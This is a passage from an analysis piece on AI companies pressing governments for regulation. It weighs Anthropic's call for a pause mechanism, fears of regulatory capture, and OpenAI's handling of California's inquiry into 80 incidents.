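This power is one reason AI companies also put pressure on governments. In June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a mechanism that could pause AI development worldwide, according to Axios. After the break-in, Altman told reporters on Capitol Hill that he had talked with White House officials about the need to slow down.

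Many people suspect self-interest, as Trump and his adviser David Sacks did in September. Scientists raised a different worry in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, where Fazl Barez of Oxford warned against companies "capturing regulation for their benefit". Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield said that the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change people see.

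A company's request for regulation isn't wrong just because it serves the company's interests. If OpenAI spends heavily on monitoring and its rivals don't, a law that requires monitoring would remove its disadvantage and might also make everyone safer. The request deserves more suspicion if the company already meets the rule and smaller rivals can't afford to, or if the company opposes stricter rules elsewhere. Companies' record on opposing stricter rules is mixed. OpenAI's president has helped to fund a campaign against state AI laws, and the bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would have overridden some of those laws.

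A company's treatment of regulators who already have power over it is better evidence of its position than what it asks of future regulators. In its reply to California's lawsuit, OpenAI promised to keep sharing information with Bonta's office and to "advance strong, practical safety standards for the entire industry". Bonta's office says OpenAI still hasn't answered its detailed questions about the 80 incidents.
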